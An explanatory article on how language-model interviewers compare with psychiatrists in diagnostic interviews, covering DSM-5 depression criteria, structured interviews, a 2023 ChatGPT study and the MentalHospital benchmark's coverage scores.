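# How chatbot doctors compare with human clinicians in diagnostic interviews

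## What a diagnostic interview has to establish

In a diagnostic interview, a clinician questions a patient to find out which condition, if any, explains the patient's symptoms. Doctors in every field hold such interviews, but psychiatrists depend on them most because no blood test or scan can settle the common psychiatric diagnoses. In recent years, researchers have used large language models, the text-generating programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, as interviewers. A doctor chatbot is a language model instructed or trained to question a patient and propose a diagnosis. Whether it does this as well as a clinician depends on what the interview has to establish and how well clinicians establish it, which is less well than one might expect.

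### From "I feel down" to a diagnosis

A hypothetical patient, a woman of thirty, begins by saying "I feel down." This is her presenting complaint, the problem a patient mentions first. It does little to narrow the diagnosis, because low mood occurs in depression, after a death, with an underactive thyroid and with heavy drinking. It also occurs in bipolar disorder, in which a person has at some time had mania (a state of abnormally high mood and energy) or its milder form, hypomania. In *Initial Psychiatric Assessment*, a chapter of the Merck Manual, Michael First advises clinicians to begin with what brought the patient in and how far the symptoms interfere with work and relationships, and to ask open-ended questions so that patients can tell the story in their own words.

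According to Empendium's *Psychiatric Examination*, the clinician then asks targeted questions to see whether the symptoms form a cluster that suggests a particular syndrome. For this patient, that means asking about sleep, appetite, energy, concentration and the things she used to enjoy. Symptom coverage is the share of such a list that the interviewer asks about.

When a patient says she sleeps badly, the interviewer should follow up on that answer. *LLM-empowered Chatbots for Psychiatrist and Patient Simulation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which compares doctor chatbots with psychiatrists, sorts follow-up questions into those about duration, cause and manifestation. The psychiatrists who advised the study said, for example, that when a patient reports feeling down, the interviewer should ask how long it has lasted before moving to the next symptom. A manifestation question is about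 the form a symptom takes in this patient's life. A patient who sleeps badly might lie awake until three, or she might sleep four hours and get up full of energy, which would point away from simple depression and toward mania.

Screening questions come next, and concern conditions other than the suspected one. One psychiatrist in the study by Chen and colleagues asked whether there had ever been a time when the patient felt the opposite of now, upbeat and full of plans. Another question was about hearing strange voices when alone. Psychiatrists asked such questions far more often than the chatbots did. A yes can overturn the suspected diagnosis or reveal comorbidity, the presence of two or more conditions in one patient. The standard warning, given by First, is that a clinician who never asks a depressed patient about past manic episodes may mistake bipolar disorder for major depression.

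According to Empendium, every psychiatric history should also include screening for harm to self and others. This risk assessment has two parts, noticing a safety concern and establishing what it means. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored them separately. If the woman remarks that it would be easier not to wake up, an attentive interviewer would notice the concern but would still need to find out whether she has a plan and the means to carry it out.

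The clinician also watches and listens throughout the interview. The mental status examination is the structured assessment of appearance, speech, mood, thought, perception and insight, and much of it needs no questions. A patient may deny anxiety while pacing the room, or smile while describing a tragedy. A chatbot that exchanges only typed messages cannot see or hear these signs.

The interview ends with a differential diagnosis, the set of conditions still compatible with what the clinician knows about the patient. The clinician uses it to choose a working diagnosis, decide what else to ask or test, and judge how urgently the patient needs care. Real interviews rarely follow this order. A patient may mention suicide in the first minute, and a good interviewer then leaves the planned order to ask about it.

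### What the criteria demand

The reason for so many kinds of question lies in how psychiatrists define disorders. Most of the research uses DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, or the World Health Organization's ICD. SAMHSA's *Impact of the DSM-IV to DSM-5 Changes on the National Survey* (2016), from the US agency for mental health and substance abuse services, sets out the criteria for major depression. The patient needs at least five of nine symptoms:

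- depressed mood
- loss of interest or pleasure
- a marked change in weight or appetite
- disturbed sleep
- agitation or slowing that others can observe
- fatigue
- worthlessness or excessive guilt
- trouble thinking, concentrating or deciding
- recurrent thoughts of death, or suicidal thoughts or acts

One of the five symptoms must be depressed mood or loss of interest. The symptoms must be new or clearly worse than before, and most of them must last most of the day, every day, for at least two weeks. They must cause significant distress or impair the patient's work, social life or other important areas of life. The interviewer must also rule out a drug or medical condition as the direct cause, a psychotic disorder that better explains the episode, and any past manic or hypomanic episode.

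Weight is almost the only item on this list that can be measured. The rest is what the patient reports or what someone observes, so the interview supplies most of the evidence. The interviewer asks about each symptom to find out whether the patient has at least five, and follows up to establish whether each has lasted long enough and does enough harm to count. Screening questions check for the exclusions, and a single answer to one of these can rule out the diagnosis. The woman may have eight of the nine symptoms and still not have major depressive disorder, because she had one manic week four years ago.

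### Free and structured interviews

In a free interview, the clinician decides what to ask next. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as shaping the questions around the person's account and the possible diagnoses that emerge from it. Most routine practice works this way, but a clinician who settles early on depression may never ask about mania.

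Structured interviews guard against that by fixing the questions in advance. With the MINI (Mini-International Neuropsychiatric Interview), the interviewer works through set modules for the major disorders, and the answers determine which questions come next. It takes a mean of 18.7 minutes and a median of 15, according to the copyright holder's page, *Mini International Neuropsychiatric Interview (MINI)*. The SCID (Structured Clinical Interview for DSM) is semistructured, so the interviewer follows set modules but may probe further. American Psychiatric Association Publishing's *About the SCID-5* specifies that the interviewer should be a clinician or trained professional who knows the DSM-5 criteria. The SCID is also slower. Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, a rehabilitation hospital that catalogues clinical instruments, gives a range of 30 to 120 minutes and calls it the gold standard for DSM diagnoses.

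Follow-up questions take up much of that extra time. The standard SCID requires the interviewer to collect descriptive examples and keep asking until there is enough information, according to an AbeBooks synopsis of the QuickSCID-5, a shortened version. The QuickSCID-5 drops this requirement, relies almost entirely on yes-or-no questions and usually takes half an hour or less.

### Doctor chatbots and stand-in patients

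A doctor chatbot can be very simple to build. Chen and colleagues wrote an instruction telling ChatGPT to play a psychiatrist, conduct a diagnostic conversation using the DSM-5 criteria and ask one question at a time. At each turn, their software sent the model this instruction and the whole conversation so far, and the model generated the next message. Other designs divide the work between models. In Mohammadi and colleagues' system, one model interviews the patient while keeping private notes on open issues, and another reads the finished transcript and either ranks the possible diagnoses or gives none.

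It is hard to compare interviewers fairly because the same real patient rarely has a first interview with several clinicians. Medical schools have long used standardized patients, people trained or briefed to play a patient from a script, which lets several interviewers face the same case. But actors cost money, and as Shi and colleagues point out, their performance varies from one encounter to the next.

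A simulated patient is a language model that plays the patient from a hidden clinical profile. Mohammadi and colleagues gave each patient a list of facts, each marked with a disclosure level. The patient may volunteer some facts, mention others once the topic comes up, reveal others only when asked directly, and at first hold back the sensitive ones. Shi and colleagues instead gave each patient about 200 written memories. For each message from the interviewer, the software selected the five memories closest in meaning, with a little randomness, and the model based its answer on them.

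Both designs are useful because the researcher knows the truth beforehand. If the profile includes a manic episode that doesn't appear in the transcript, the interviewer missed it. Most comparisons between chatbots and clinicians also depend on how faithfully a language model imitates a real patient.

### Recall and precision of questions

Chen and colleagues measure questioning in two ways. Symptom recall, also called symptom coverage, is the share of topics on a reference list that the interviewer asks about. Symptom precision is the share of the symptoms asked about that the patient has.

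Their list for depression has 12 topics: emotion, interest, social function, energy, sleep, thinking ability, weight and appetite, somatic (bodily) symptoms, self-worth, self-harm or suicide, history, and screening for other disorders. Suppose a hurried interviewer sees the woman who feels down and asks about eight of them: emotion, interest, sleep, energy, thinking ability, appetite, somatic symptoms and self-harm. She has the first five problems and not the other three. Then

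recall = 8 / 12 ≈ 67%

precision = 5 / 8 = 62.5%

Recall gives every topic the same weight, so it doesn't show whether an interviewer missed an important one. The hurried interviewer scored 67% but left out social function, self-worth, history and screening, and so would have missed a past manic episode. An interviewer who screened for mania but skipped somatic symptoms, appetite, energy and interest would get the same score.

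Precision measures efficiency. Chen and colleagues introduced it because a long run of "no" answers makes patients feel that the process is mechanical. But screening questions usually get a "no", and clinicians need those answers to rule conditions out, so thorough screening tends to lower precision. High precision can mean that the interviewer is skilled, or that they ask only about what the patient has already hinted at.

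### How much human clinicians miss

Even a good doctor may score well below 100% on recall. Roter and Hall (1987) tested physicians with standardized patients and found that they elicited only around 55% of the information experts had judged important, as Shi and colleagues report. The amount patients disclosed correlated more strongly with open-ended questions (0.72) than with closed ones (0.37). In a later study with standardized patients, *Details acquired from medical history and patients' experience of empathy* (2013), participants asked for 56.4% of 123 important items. They did better on current symptoms (61.1%) than on the rest of the history (52.0%), and the average for a single case ranged from 46.6% to 70.9%.

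In psychiatry, the best evidence comes from comparing routine interviews with structured ones. *Psychiatric diagnosis in clinical practice* (Zimmerman and Mattia, 1999) compared two groups of 500 patients at a single outpatient practice. The first group had an ordinary free interview. The practice then changed its method, and the second group had a structured interview, the SCID. The groups were similar in demographics and in their scores on symptom questionnaires. Clinicians found three or more disorders in fewer than 10% of the first group and more than a third of the second. Anxiety disorders were among those the free interviews missed most often.

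Those were different patients, so differences between them could explain some of the gap. A Swedish study, *Recognition of personality disorder and anxiety disorder comorbidity* (2020), avoids this problem by comparing two assessments of the same 274 people in treatment for depression. Their medical records showed an anxiety disorder in 33, and a structured assessment found one in 159. For panic disorder the figures were 1 and 47. However, the records may not show all the anxiety that clinicians noticed, since a clinician may not write it down as a separate diagnosis in a depressed patient.

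Nöhles, Adam and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Frequency and correlates of inaccurate psychiatric diagnoses in 401 adults*, which compared routine diagnoses with the MINI among inpatients at German university hospitals who had suicidal thoughts and a clinician's diagnosis of major depression. Clinicians had recorded anxiety disorders in 7.5% of the patients, while the MINI interviewers found them in 45.1%. For substance use disorders, the figures were 11.0% and 28.4%. The MINI interviewers disagreed much less often with the depression diagnosis, rejecting it in 42 patients (10.5%). Nearly half of those 42 had bipolar disorder, which matters for treatment because an antidepressant without a mood stabilizer raises such a patient's risk of mania.

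*Does method matter?* (2023), a study of people first admitted to hospital with psychosis, argues that the SCID, a structured interview, is itself a questionable standard. DSM encourages clinicians to make as many diagnoses as the full picture needs, and the SCID interviewer goes through them in a fixed order. A clinician who starts from the patient's life history may see the same anxiety and low mood as parts of one developing schizophrenia. On this view, some of the "missed" comorbidity comes from the counting method. This is a fair objection to counts of extra diagnoses, but it is weaker when the structured interview replaces the main diagnosis, as it did for the German inpatients with bipolar disorder.

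Patients' accounts of bipolar disorder suggest how such errors come about. Hirschfeld, Lewis and Vornik (2003), in *Perceptions and Impact of Bipolar Disorder*, analyzed 600 questionnaires from members of American support groups. Of the respondents, 69% said they had been misdiagnosed, most often with depression. Those who were misdiagnosed consulted a mean of four physicians before receiving the correct diagnosis, and over a third of them waited ten years or more for it after first seeking treatment. The sample is weak because nobody verified the diagnoses, the response rate is unknown, and people who join a support group may have had a harder time than most.

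Only about 40% of the respondents had mentioned racing thoughts or elevated mood to their doctors, and 26% had mentioned reckless behavior, although most had experienced each of these before their diagnosis. Among the misdiagnosed, 60% blamed the professionals' poor understanding of the disorder and only 28% blamed their own incomplete reporting. Both explanations can be true of the same interview. A person who seeks help for depression has little reason to bring up a month when everything went wonderfully, so the interviewer will learn about it only by asking.

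Clinicians also diagnose bipolar disorder in people who don't have it. *Overdiagnosis of Bipolar Disorder* reviews seven studies, in which overdiagnosis rates ranged from 4.8% to 67%. In the studies that used the SCID as the standard, clinicians were usually right when they had not diagnosed bipolar disorder, but much less reliably right when they had. So a chatbot that asked everyone about mania would catch some of the patients Hirschfeld and colleagues described, but it would also add to the false diagnoses if it accepted every "yes" without asking how long the high mood lasted and what the patient did during it.

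## The 2023 study that set psychiatrists beside ChatGPT

Chen and colleagues built their doctor chatbots on gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released to outside developers in March 2023 (Fortune, 2023). According to OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, the same model ran in ChatGPT at the time. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so the scores below describe only chatbots of that year. The study's comparison with psychiatrists has stayed relevant longer. The psychiatrists spread their questions more evenly over the symptoms than the chatbots did, screened for other disorders, and asked more about what each symptom was like.

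### Three versions of one prompt

The team first asked seven psychiatrists what a good doctor chatbot should do. They said it should ask about all the key symptoms of depression, follow up on the patient's answers, and show enough empathy that the patient talks freely. They also advised limiting the project to depression, because diagnostic standards differ so much between disorders.

ChatGPT's first prompt (its written instructions) was simply to play a psychiatrist and hold a professional diagnostic conversation based on DSM-5. Its questions were consistent with the manual, but it asked about nearly all the symptoms in a single message. It also gave a diagnosis in fewer than five turns, before it had enough information to support one.

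For the second version, the team added a list of topics to cover and told the chatbot to ask one question at a time. The psychiatrists now found it indifferent. It moved on to the next topic whatever the patient answered, without offering comfort or asking more about what the patient had just described.

In the third prompt, the researchers told the chatbot to act as an "empathetic and kind" psychiatrist and ask about the duration, causes and manifestations of symptoms. Without examples, its questions were superficial, and it showed empathy only by thanking patients for their answers. After adding examples, the researchers judged that the prompt met all three of the psychiatrists' aims and stopped revising it. No version of the prompt included an instruction to check for other disorders.

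### Fourteen volunteers and four chatbots

The researchers recruited 14 volunteers aged 18 to 31, ten of them women, through online advertisements. Each volunteer first filled in the Beck Depression Inventory, a self-report questionnaire, and the researchers treated the result as the correct answer for how severe the person's depression was. By this measure, four volunteers had no depression, three had mild depression, four moderate and three severe. Each volunteer then talked to four chatbots in random order and rated them from 1 to 4.

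Chatbot D1 used the full third prompt. D2 used the same prompt without the empathy instructions, and D3 used it without the topic list. The paper's appendix swaps the labels on the D2 and D3 prompts, but the descriptions in the main text match the results, in which D3 showed empathy and covered few topics.

D4 was an older type of chatbot, a smaller language model trained on examples of the task. The examples came from a Chinese dataset, also called D4. For *D4*, Yao, Shi and colleagues (2022) trained paid workers to act out depression consultations and kept the 1,339 consultations that passed their quality checks. The workers who played doctors had to get information on 41 symptom items, with questions ranging from mild symptoms to severe ones.

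| | D1: full prompt | D2: no empathy instructions | D3: no topic list | D4: trained on acted dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom recall | 58.9% | 66.1% | 38.1% | 61.9% |
| Symptom precision | 72.4% | 71.9% | 92.2% | 49.6% |
| Follow-up questions, share of all questions | 25.1% | 27.6% | 32.6% | 41.4% |
| Questions per turn | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Turns per interview | 25.6 | 24.0 | 22.7 | 40.9 |
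| Correct severity | 36.4% | 18.2% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Patients' rating of expertise (1 to 4) | 2.93 | 3.00 | 3.71 | 3.29 |

With 12 topics for each of 14 volunteers, a perfect interviewer would have covered 168. The recall scores correspond to 99, 111, 64 and 104 of these. D2 covered 12 more topics than D1 over 14 interviews, or less than one per patient. Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra instructions about empathy interfered with D1's questioning. This is possible, but the difference is too small to show whether they did.

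The topic list had a larger effect. Without it, D3 covered fewer than five of the 12 topics in an average interview, while D1 and D2 covered seven or eight. But the list in the prompt was shorter than the list used for scoring. Its eight topics were emotion, interest, energy, sleep, appetite and weight, social function, history, and suicide or self-harm. It omitted thinking ability, somatic symptoms, self-worth and screening. A chatbot that asked about every topic in its prompt and nothing else would score

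8 / 12 ≈ 66.7%

which is almost exactly what D2 achieved. The recall of D1 and D2 thus depended heavily on what the researchers had written down for them. The omissions matter clinically too. Trouble concentrating, feelings of worthlessness, and agitation or slowing are three of the nine DSM-5 symptoms of major depression, and the prompt's list covered none of them.

Chen and colleagues divided questions into those that open a topic ("How have you been feeling lately?") and those that build on an answer, such as whether anything recent might have contributed to the feeling. D3 had a higher share of follow-up questions than D1 or D2, which the researchers took as a sign of professional skill. But D3 also asked fewer questions altogether, so its higher share didn't mean more follow-up questions. Multiplying the averages in the table gives roughly 10 follow-up questions per interview for D1,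 13 for D2, 9 for D3 and 16 for D4. D3 also covered fewer topics, though, and asked about two follow-up questions on each, compared with about one and a half for D1 and D2.

The volunteers gave D3 the highest ratings for fluency, empathy and expertise, although it had skipped more than half of what the researchers thought a depression interview should cover. Chen and colleagues attributed the ratings to its freer style. With no list to work through, it could follow what the patient brought up, and patients answered "no" to few of its questions. Patients can't tell when a chatbot has failed to ask about suicide or past mania, so their ratings are poor evidence of a thorough interview. D1, which the researchers had expected to win, came last on three of the four ratings. It said "I understand your feelings" several times in one conversation, which made its sympathy seem prewritten.

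The severity scores are the study's weakest results. The chatbots chose among four levels, so guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. The percentages fit 4 correct out of 11 for D1, 2 out of 11 for D2 and 5 out of 9 for D3, which suggests that several of the 14 interviews produced no scorable severity rating. With so few cases, one patient shifts a score by nine to eleven percentage points. D3's apparent lead in diagnosis, despite its poor coverage, could easily be due to chance.

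Some failures were more basic. One volunteer described their sleep as "por", a misspelling of "poor". The chatbot replied that it understood and went on to ask about diet and weight. When the researchers later had ChatGPT list this volunteer's symptoms, it left out poor sleep. When another volunteer answered a question about tiredness by mentioning sleepiness at noon, the chatbot asked again whether they felt tired or drowsy.

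### What the psychiatrists did differently

The human interviews in the comparison came from a second experiment, in which nine practicing psychiatrists and two graduate students in psychiatry interviewed simulated patients. None of them had worked on the prompts. Each talked to two versions of the simulated patient, and their main task was to judge how much the simulated patients resembled real ones.

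The plainer version, P1, had a list of symptoms and an instruction to mention only one at a time. Psychiatrists who tried it during development found it too calm, too polite and too ready to describe its symptoms in the language of the diagnostic manual. For the second version, P2, the researchers told the model to be vague and colloquial, to let its mood vary, and to resist the doctor. ChatGPT tended to lose these traits after the first few exchanges, so at every turn the software added a short reminder, hidden from the doctor, to the doctor's latest message.

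To compare the interviews, the researchers had ChatGPT label the topic and type of each question, and three annotators then checked the labels. Most of the chatbots concentrated on emotion and sleep. The psychiatrists spread their questions more evenly across topics, though they asked somewhat more about emotion, somatic symptoms and social function.

The psychiatrists screened for social phobia as well as mania and hallucinations, which the chatbots rarely did. One psychiatrist asked whether the patient was anxious only about social interactions or about other areas of life too. The answer helps distinguish social phobia from a more general anxiety disorder, and either can accompany depression.

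Psychiatrists and chatbots followed up on the duration and cause of symptoms about equally often. Psychiatrists far more often asked how symptoms manifested, such as what "sleeping badly" or "feeling down" meant for a particular patient.

The psychiatrists, however, made supportive remarks less often than the chatbots with empathy instructions, though they used every kind the researchers counted. When asked why, they cited the short time available in real outpatient clinics and the difference between talking to a chatbot and talking to a person. The second explanation is a problem for the whole comparison, because doctors who comfort a chatbot less than they would a patient may also question it differently.

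### Volunteers on one side, simulations on the other

The chatbots questioned human volunteers and the psychiatrists questioned ChatGPT, so they never interviewed the same patients. This matters most for the manifestation questions. Chen and colleagues explain that psychiatrists ask them to make sense of patients' vague expressions, but P2 was vague because the researchers had told it to be. A chatbot facing the same evasive patient might have asked more of these questions too. The paper shows only a single result for the psychiatrists. Separate results for P1 and P2 would help, since a difference that also appeared with P1, the plainer patient, would be harder to attribute to vagueness.

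The psychiatrists' interviews also had more turns, averaging 32 with P1 and 33 with P2, against 23 to 26 for the three ChatGPT interviewers. The psychiatrists' messages were less than a third as long as those of the ChatGPT interviewers, while the simulated patients' answers were about four to five times as long as the volunteers'. So the psychiatrists had more chances to ask questions and more material in each answer to ask about. Typing may explain some of this, since volunteers have to type every word, while a language model can easily generate a paragraph.

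The simulated patients were rough copies of the volunteers, so the two groups were more alike than they might seem. To make the simulated patients' symptom lists, the researchers had ChatGPT summarize the volunteers' conversations with the doctor chatbots, and a psychiatrist then revised each list. One list printed in the paper includes mood swings and talkativeness, either of which could lead a psychiatrist to ask about mania. The volunteer had already mentioned these symptoms to the chatbots, so the chatbots had the same cue to ask about it.

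However, the copying limited what the study could measure. A symptom that no chatbot had asked about could get onto the list only if the volunteer happened to mention it or the psychiatrist added it. If a volunteer had once had a manic episode and nobody asked about it, the simulated copy would have had no such episode for a psychiatrist to discover. The study can show that psychiatrists asked about mania, but not how many missed diagnoses those questions would have caught.

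The simulated patients also strayed from their symptom lists. With P1, 15% of the symptoms they reported were not on their lists, and they left out 9% of the symptoms that were. With P2, the figures were 18% and 12%. The psychiatrists rated their realism at only 1.93 out of 4 for P1 and 2.21 for P2. P2's instructions made the patients seem more human, but these patients also invented more symptoms, perhaps because the model put more weight on manner of speaking than on medical facts.

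A later paper, *The Average Patient* (2026), compared patients simulated by 17 language models with real respondents who had the same total questionnaire scores. In interviews, simulated patients given only a severity, such as "moderate", appeared to have all eight of the main depressive symptoms other than suicidal thoughts in at least 97.5% of cases, compared with 49% to 85% of real people with the same scores. An interviewer learns little from a patient who says "yes" to almost every question. Giving the model a real person's pattern of symptoms restored half to two thirds of the natural variation.

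Chen and colleagues based their patients on symptom lists from individual volunteers, so those patients were probably less alike than patients defined by severity alone. But the three lists printed in the paper each have ten or eleven entries, and a patient with that many symptoms would have one to report in answer to almost any question about depression.

More recent studies avoid the mismatch between patients. Shi and colleagues gave clinicians and a chatbot the same simulated patients and matched the number of messages. *MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scored experts, trainees and language models in the same simulated clinic.

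### How much of the gap was built in

Even with identical patients, the 2023 results would not show how large the gap was. The study reports the psychiatrists' questioning only in charts and short descriptions, with no recall score, precision score or share of follow-up questions to compare with the chatbots'. Chen and colleagues call the human doctors an upper bound for their chatbots, but never calculated how many of the 12 topics a psychiatrist covered. An even distribution of questions doesn't guarantee wide coverage, since an interviewer can divide attention equally among six topics and ignore the rest. In the older tests with standardized patients, physicians obtained only a little over half of the important information, so D2's 66% might have matched or beaten the psychiatrists.

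Some of the difference in topics comes from the prompt. The psychiatrists put particular weight on somatic symptoms, which were not on the list of topics D1 and D2 had to cover. Social function was on the list, so the chatbots' relative neglect of it is better evidence that they interviewed differently from the psychiatrists.

The list of eight assigned topics also omitted screening, so it did little to direct the chatbot to screen. The prompt still allowed screening, because it required the chatbot to cover "at least" the listed topics and to follow the DSM-5 criteria, which rule out the diagnosis in patients with past mania. A psychiatrist takes an instruction to use those criteria as an instruction to ask about mania. The model could very likely have stated the rule if asked, but it seldom asked patients about past mania.

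D3 offers a better test because it had the same instruction to follow DSM-5 but no list limiting what it could ask. If the list had been the only obstacle, D3 should have screened more, yet Chen and colleagues describe screening as rare among the chatbots in general. D4 is harder to interpret. Yao and colleagues had included screening among the topic labels in its training dialogues, but a similar model they trained was poor at predicting when a doctor would screen.

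D3 is a limited example because it also skipped most of the ordinary symptoms of depression, and nearly everything it did ask about was something the patient turned out to have. Its failure to ask about mania may have had more to do with a tendency to stay close to what the patient had already brought up than with neglect of other disorders.

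## Symptom coverage: which topics get asked about

Chen and colleagues did not count how many topics their psychiatrists covered. MentalHospital, a simulated psychiatric clinic that Yang and colleagues released in July 2026, scores humans and language models on coverage of the same reference list. Eight experts (five psychiatrists and three psychology specialists) elicited 82.4% of the items on the list, 14 medical trainees elicited 78.2%, and the best language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, elicited 69.1%. These figures depend heavily on the list, and a chatbot can score higher than humans on a different one.

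### How MentalHospital scores an interview

Yang and colleagues started with 1,193 anonymized psychiatric records from six medical centers. The records cover 76 disorders, and 308 of the patients had more than one diagnosis. A language model broke each record into checkpoints, which are short statements such as "Consciousness was clear". Psychiatrists then removed or rewrote any that were wrong, redundant or ambiguous.

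The simulated patient comes from the same record. Checkpoints about the presenting complaint and the course of the illness supply the facts, and checkpoints from the mental status examination determine how the patient behaves and speaks. If the interviewer asks for details of a symptom, the software retrieves a first-person memory of it. With each reply, the model playing the patient also lists the checkpoints it has just used, and the interviewer gets credit for those:

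coverage = (presenting-complaint checkpoints revealed + mental-status checkpoints revealed) / (all checkpoints of both kinds)

In one published case, the patient reports anxiety and strange sounds. GPT-5.5 asked whether these were like someone whispering in the ear or came from outside. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, expressed sympathy and asked the patient to say more. The percentages given for the two interviews fit a record with 23 presenting-complaint checkpoints and 17 for mental status:

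GPT-5.5: (23 + 13) / 40 = 90%

Qwen3-14B: (1 + 2) / 40 = 7.5%

Credit depends on the patient's reply, so a good question scores nothing if the patient evades it, and a vague question can score highly if the patient is talkative. Patients who say "yes" too readily, like many of those in *The Average Patient*, would inflate everyone's score. MentalHospital's patients have less freedom to invent because they must stay within the record.

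Simulated patients also withhold some information. Yang and colleagues asked each of 20 simulated patients 12 test questions about facts in their records, and the patients disclosed 88.9% of the expected checkpoints. The experts' 82.4% was therefore probably not far below the most these patients would reveal, although an interviewer could exceed 88.9% by asking again.

### Large differences between models

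Coverage varied too widely among the language models for an average to describe any of them well. Yang and colleagues write that they tested 12 models, though their results table lists 11. Baichuan-M2, a model trained for medicine, covered 51.3% of the checkpoints. DeepSeek-V4-Pro covered 31.0%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 covered 30.4%, the same as QwQ-32B, a much smaller model. GPT-5.5 led Claude Sonnet 4.6 by almost 39 points, nearly three times the experts' lead over GPT-5.5.

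One possible reason is that each model controls when its interview ends. Yang and colleagues don't report how long the interviews lasted, so Claude may have asked poor questions or too few. They also don't report how many patients each expert or trainee interviewed, so it's hard to judge how precise the human scores are.

### Why mental status is hard to elicit by text

GPT-5.5 brought out 85.4% of the presenting-complaint checkpoints but only 55.7% of those for mental status. The other four models with a published breakdown also scored lower on mental status. Qwen3-14B, for example, scored 44.4% on the presenting complaint and 12.6% on mental status.

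A typed interview hides signs that a clinician would normally see or hear. One record printed in the paper describes a young man as appropriately dressed and expressionless, with a low voice, impaired attention and answers that didn't fit the questions. In MentalHospital, the simulated patient can add a short description of visible behavior in parentheses. The interviewer must ask about anything the description leaves out, but questions can't reveal every sign. For example, a patient who gives irrelevant answers is unlikely to report doing so. Yang and colleagues tried animated digital patients but found their faces and voices too inaccurate for psychiatric assessment.

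Text alone doesn't explain the gap, because the human experts also had only text. Their score has no published breakdown, but the overall figures allow a rough estimate. GPT-5.5's total of 69.1% is close to the midpoint of its two partial scores (70.6%), which suggests that mental status makes up about half the list. If so, even experts who had drawn out every presenting-complaint checkpoint would have needed about 65% on mental status to reach their total:

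(100% + 65%) / 2 = 82.5%

They very likely missed some of the presenting complaint, in which case they did better still on mental status.

Yang and colleagues conclude that language models do not give enough weight to the mental status examination. The prompt may be partly responsible, since its instructions for the interview stage are to collect "clinical history information" and do not mention mental status, though a psychiatrist would assess it without being told. It is unclear how much adding a sentence about it to the prompt would help.

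After the interview, each model wrote a clinical note. GPT-5.5's notes contained 65.9% of the mental-status checkpoints, more than its interviews had revealed. The simulated patients may have failed to list some of what they showed, or GPT-5.5 may have filled in normal findings, such as clear consciousness, without checking them. By contrast, coverage of the presenting complaint fell from 85.4% in the interviews to 55.3% in the notes.

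### What goes into the 37-point gap

The strongest language model scored 37.28 percentage points below clinicians in "objective psychiatric competence", according to the paper's abstract. This figure is an average over five tasks, one of which is interviewing.

| Task (scores in %) | Experts | Trainees | GPT-5.5 | Baichuan-M2 | Experts' lead over GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview coverage | 82.35 | 78.23 | 69.06 | 51.29 | 13.29 |
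| Choice of examinations | 91.90 | 71.05 | 22.99 | 24.76 | 68.91 |
| Clinical note | 88.67 | 82.91 | 45.44 | 50.54 | 43.23 |
| Diagnostic category | 90.59 | 81.42 | 70.23 | 80.56 | 20.36 |
| Specific disorder | 83.24 | 72.58 | 49.85 | 43.19 | 33.39 |
| Average | 87.35 | 77.24 | 51.51 | 50.07 | 35.84 |

The 37.28 points are the experts' lead over Baichuan-M2, which the main text describes as the strongest medical-specific model. GPT-5.5 has a slightly higher average, so the gap to the best model is about 35.8 points. Little of that gap comes from interviewing. The experts' five leads over GPT-5.5 total 179 points, with 13 from the interview and 69 from the choice of examinations. Without the examinations, the average gap would be 27.6 points.

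The examination score is also the hardest to interpret. The reference list consists of the tests in the patient's hospital record. For the young man described above, these included liver and kidney function, a blood count, a chest X-ray, an electrocardiogram and an electroencephalogram, none of which showed an obvious abnormality. These look like routine admission tests. But the models were told to request only tests necessary for the diagnosis, so a model that followed this instruction closely would miss much of the list.

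The models also had to name each test unaided, while MentalHospital's interface for human users lists the available tests. If the experts used that interface in the comparison, they could choose from the list, and the 69-point gap may reflect this difference in the task more than a difference in clinical judgment.

### Four ways to score the same interview

MentalHospital uses a different list for each patient and gives credit for what the patient reveals. Chen and colleagues used the same 12 symptom topics for everyone and gave credit for asking. Shi and colleagues also used one list for all patients. Its ten yes-or-no fields cover family psychiatric history, employment, living situation, relationship status, children, earlier psychiatric treatment, and use of alcohol, tobacco, cannabis and other substances, but not current symptoms. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric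 intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) reports an all-or-nothing measure that counts an interview as incomplete if it misses a single critical topic.

For example, suppose two interviewers each ask ten questions of the woman who feels down and who had a manic week four years ago. The symptom-focused interview covers mood, interest, sleep, appetite, energy, concentration, self-worth, suicidal thoughts, how she is managing at work, and alcohol. The background-focused interview covers mood, sleep, suicidal thoughts, past mania, earlier treatment, mental illness in the family, whom she lives with, her partner, her children, and alcohol. Suppose her record yields 20 checkpoints, and her replies reveal 11 of them in the symptom-focused interview and 8 in the background-focused one.

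| Reference list | Symptom-focused interview | Background-focused interview |
|---|---|---|
| 12 symptom topics | 9 / 12 = 75% | 5 / 12 = 42% |
| 20 checkpoints from her record | 11 / 20 = 55% | 8 / 20 = 40% |
| 10 biographical fields | 2 / 10 = 20% | 6 / 10 = 60% |
| Critical topics (suicide, past mania) | incomplete | complete |

The symptom-focused interviewer scores higher on two of the four lists and lower on the other two. That interviewer scores 75% on the list most like a psychiatric interview but still misses the manic week, and therefore the right diagnosis.

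Published results differ in the same way. On Shi and colleagues' biographical fields, a chatbot scored 88% and clinicians 39%, while on MentalHospital's checkpoints every model scored below the experts. MentalHospital's interview score counts only the presenting complaint and mental status, though the notes are also scored on past and family history. A clinician with twenty minutes and a distressed patient might reasonably leave the question about children for later. That would miss a tenth of the biographical list but wouldn't lower the MentalHospital interview score.

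Chatbots also don't always ask about a patient's background. In the medical consultations of *MedRoundsQA* (2026), a DeepSeek model asked about roughly a third of the available details on examinations and physical changes, 11% of those on symptoms, 3% to 4% of those on history, and about 1% of those on lifestyle, which includes smoking and drinking.

All-or-nothing scores look alarming for a different reason. Schmidgall and colleagues' trained chatbot left out at least one critical topic in 60.6% of simulated interviews, but as they explain, this measures exhaustive completeness and isn't a rate of acute safety errors. An interviewer who had a 95% chance of covering each of 20 topics, independently of the others, would still miss at least one in 64% of interviews:

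1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

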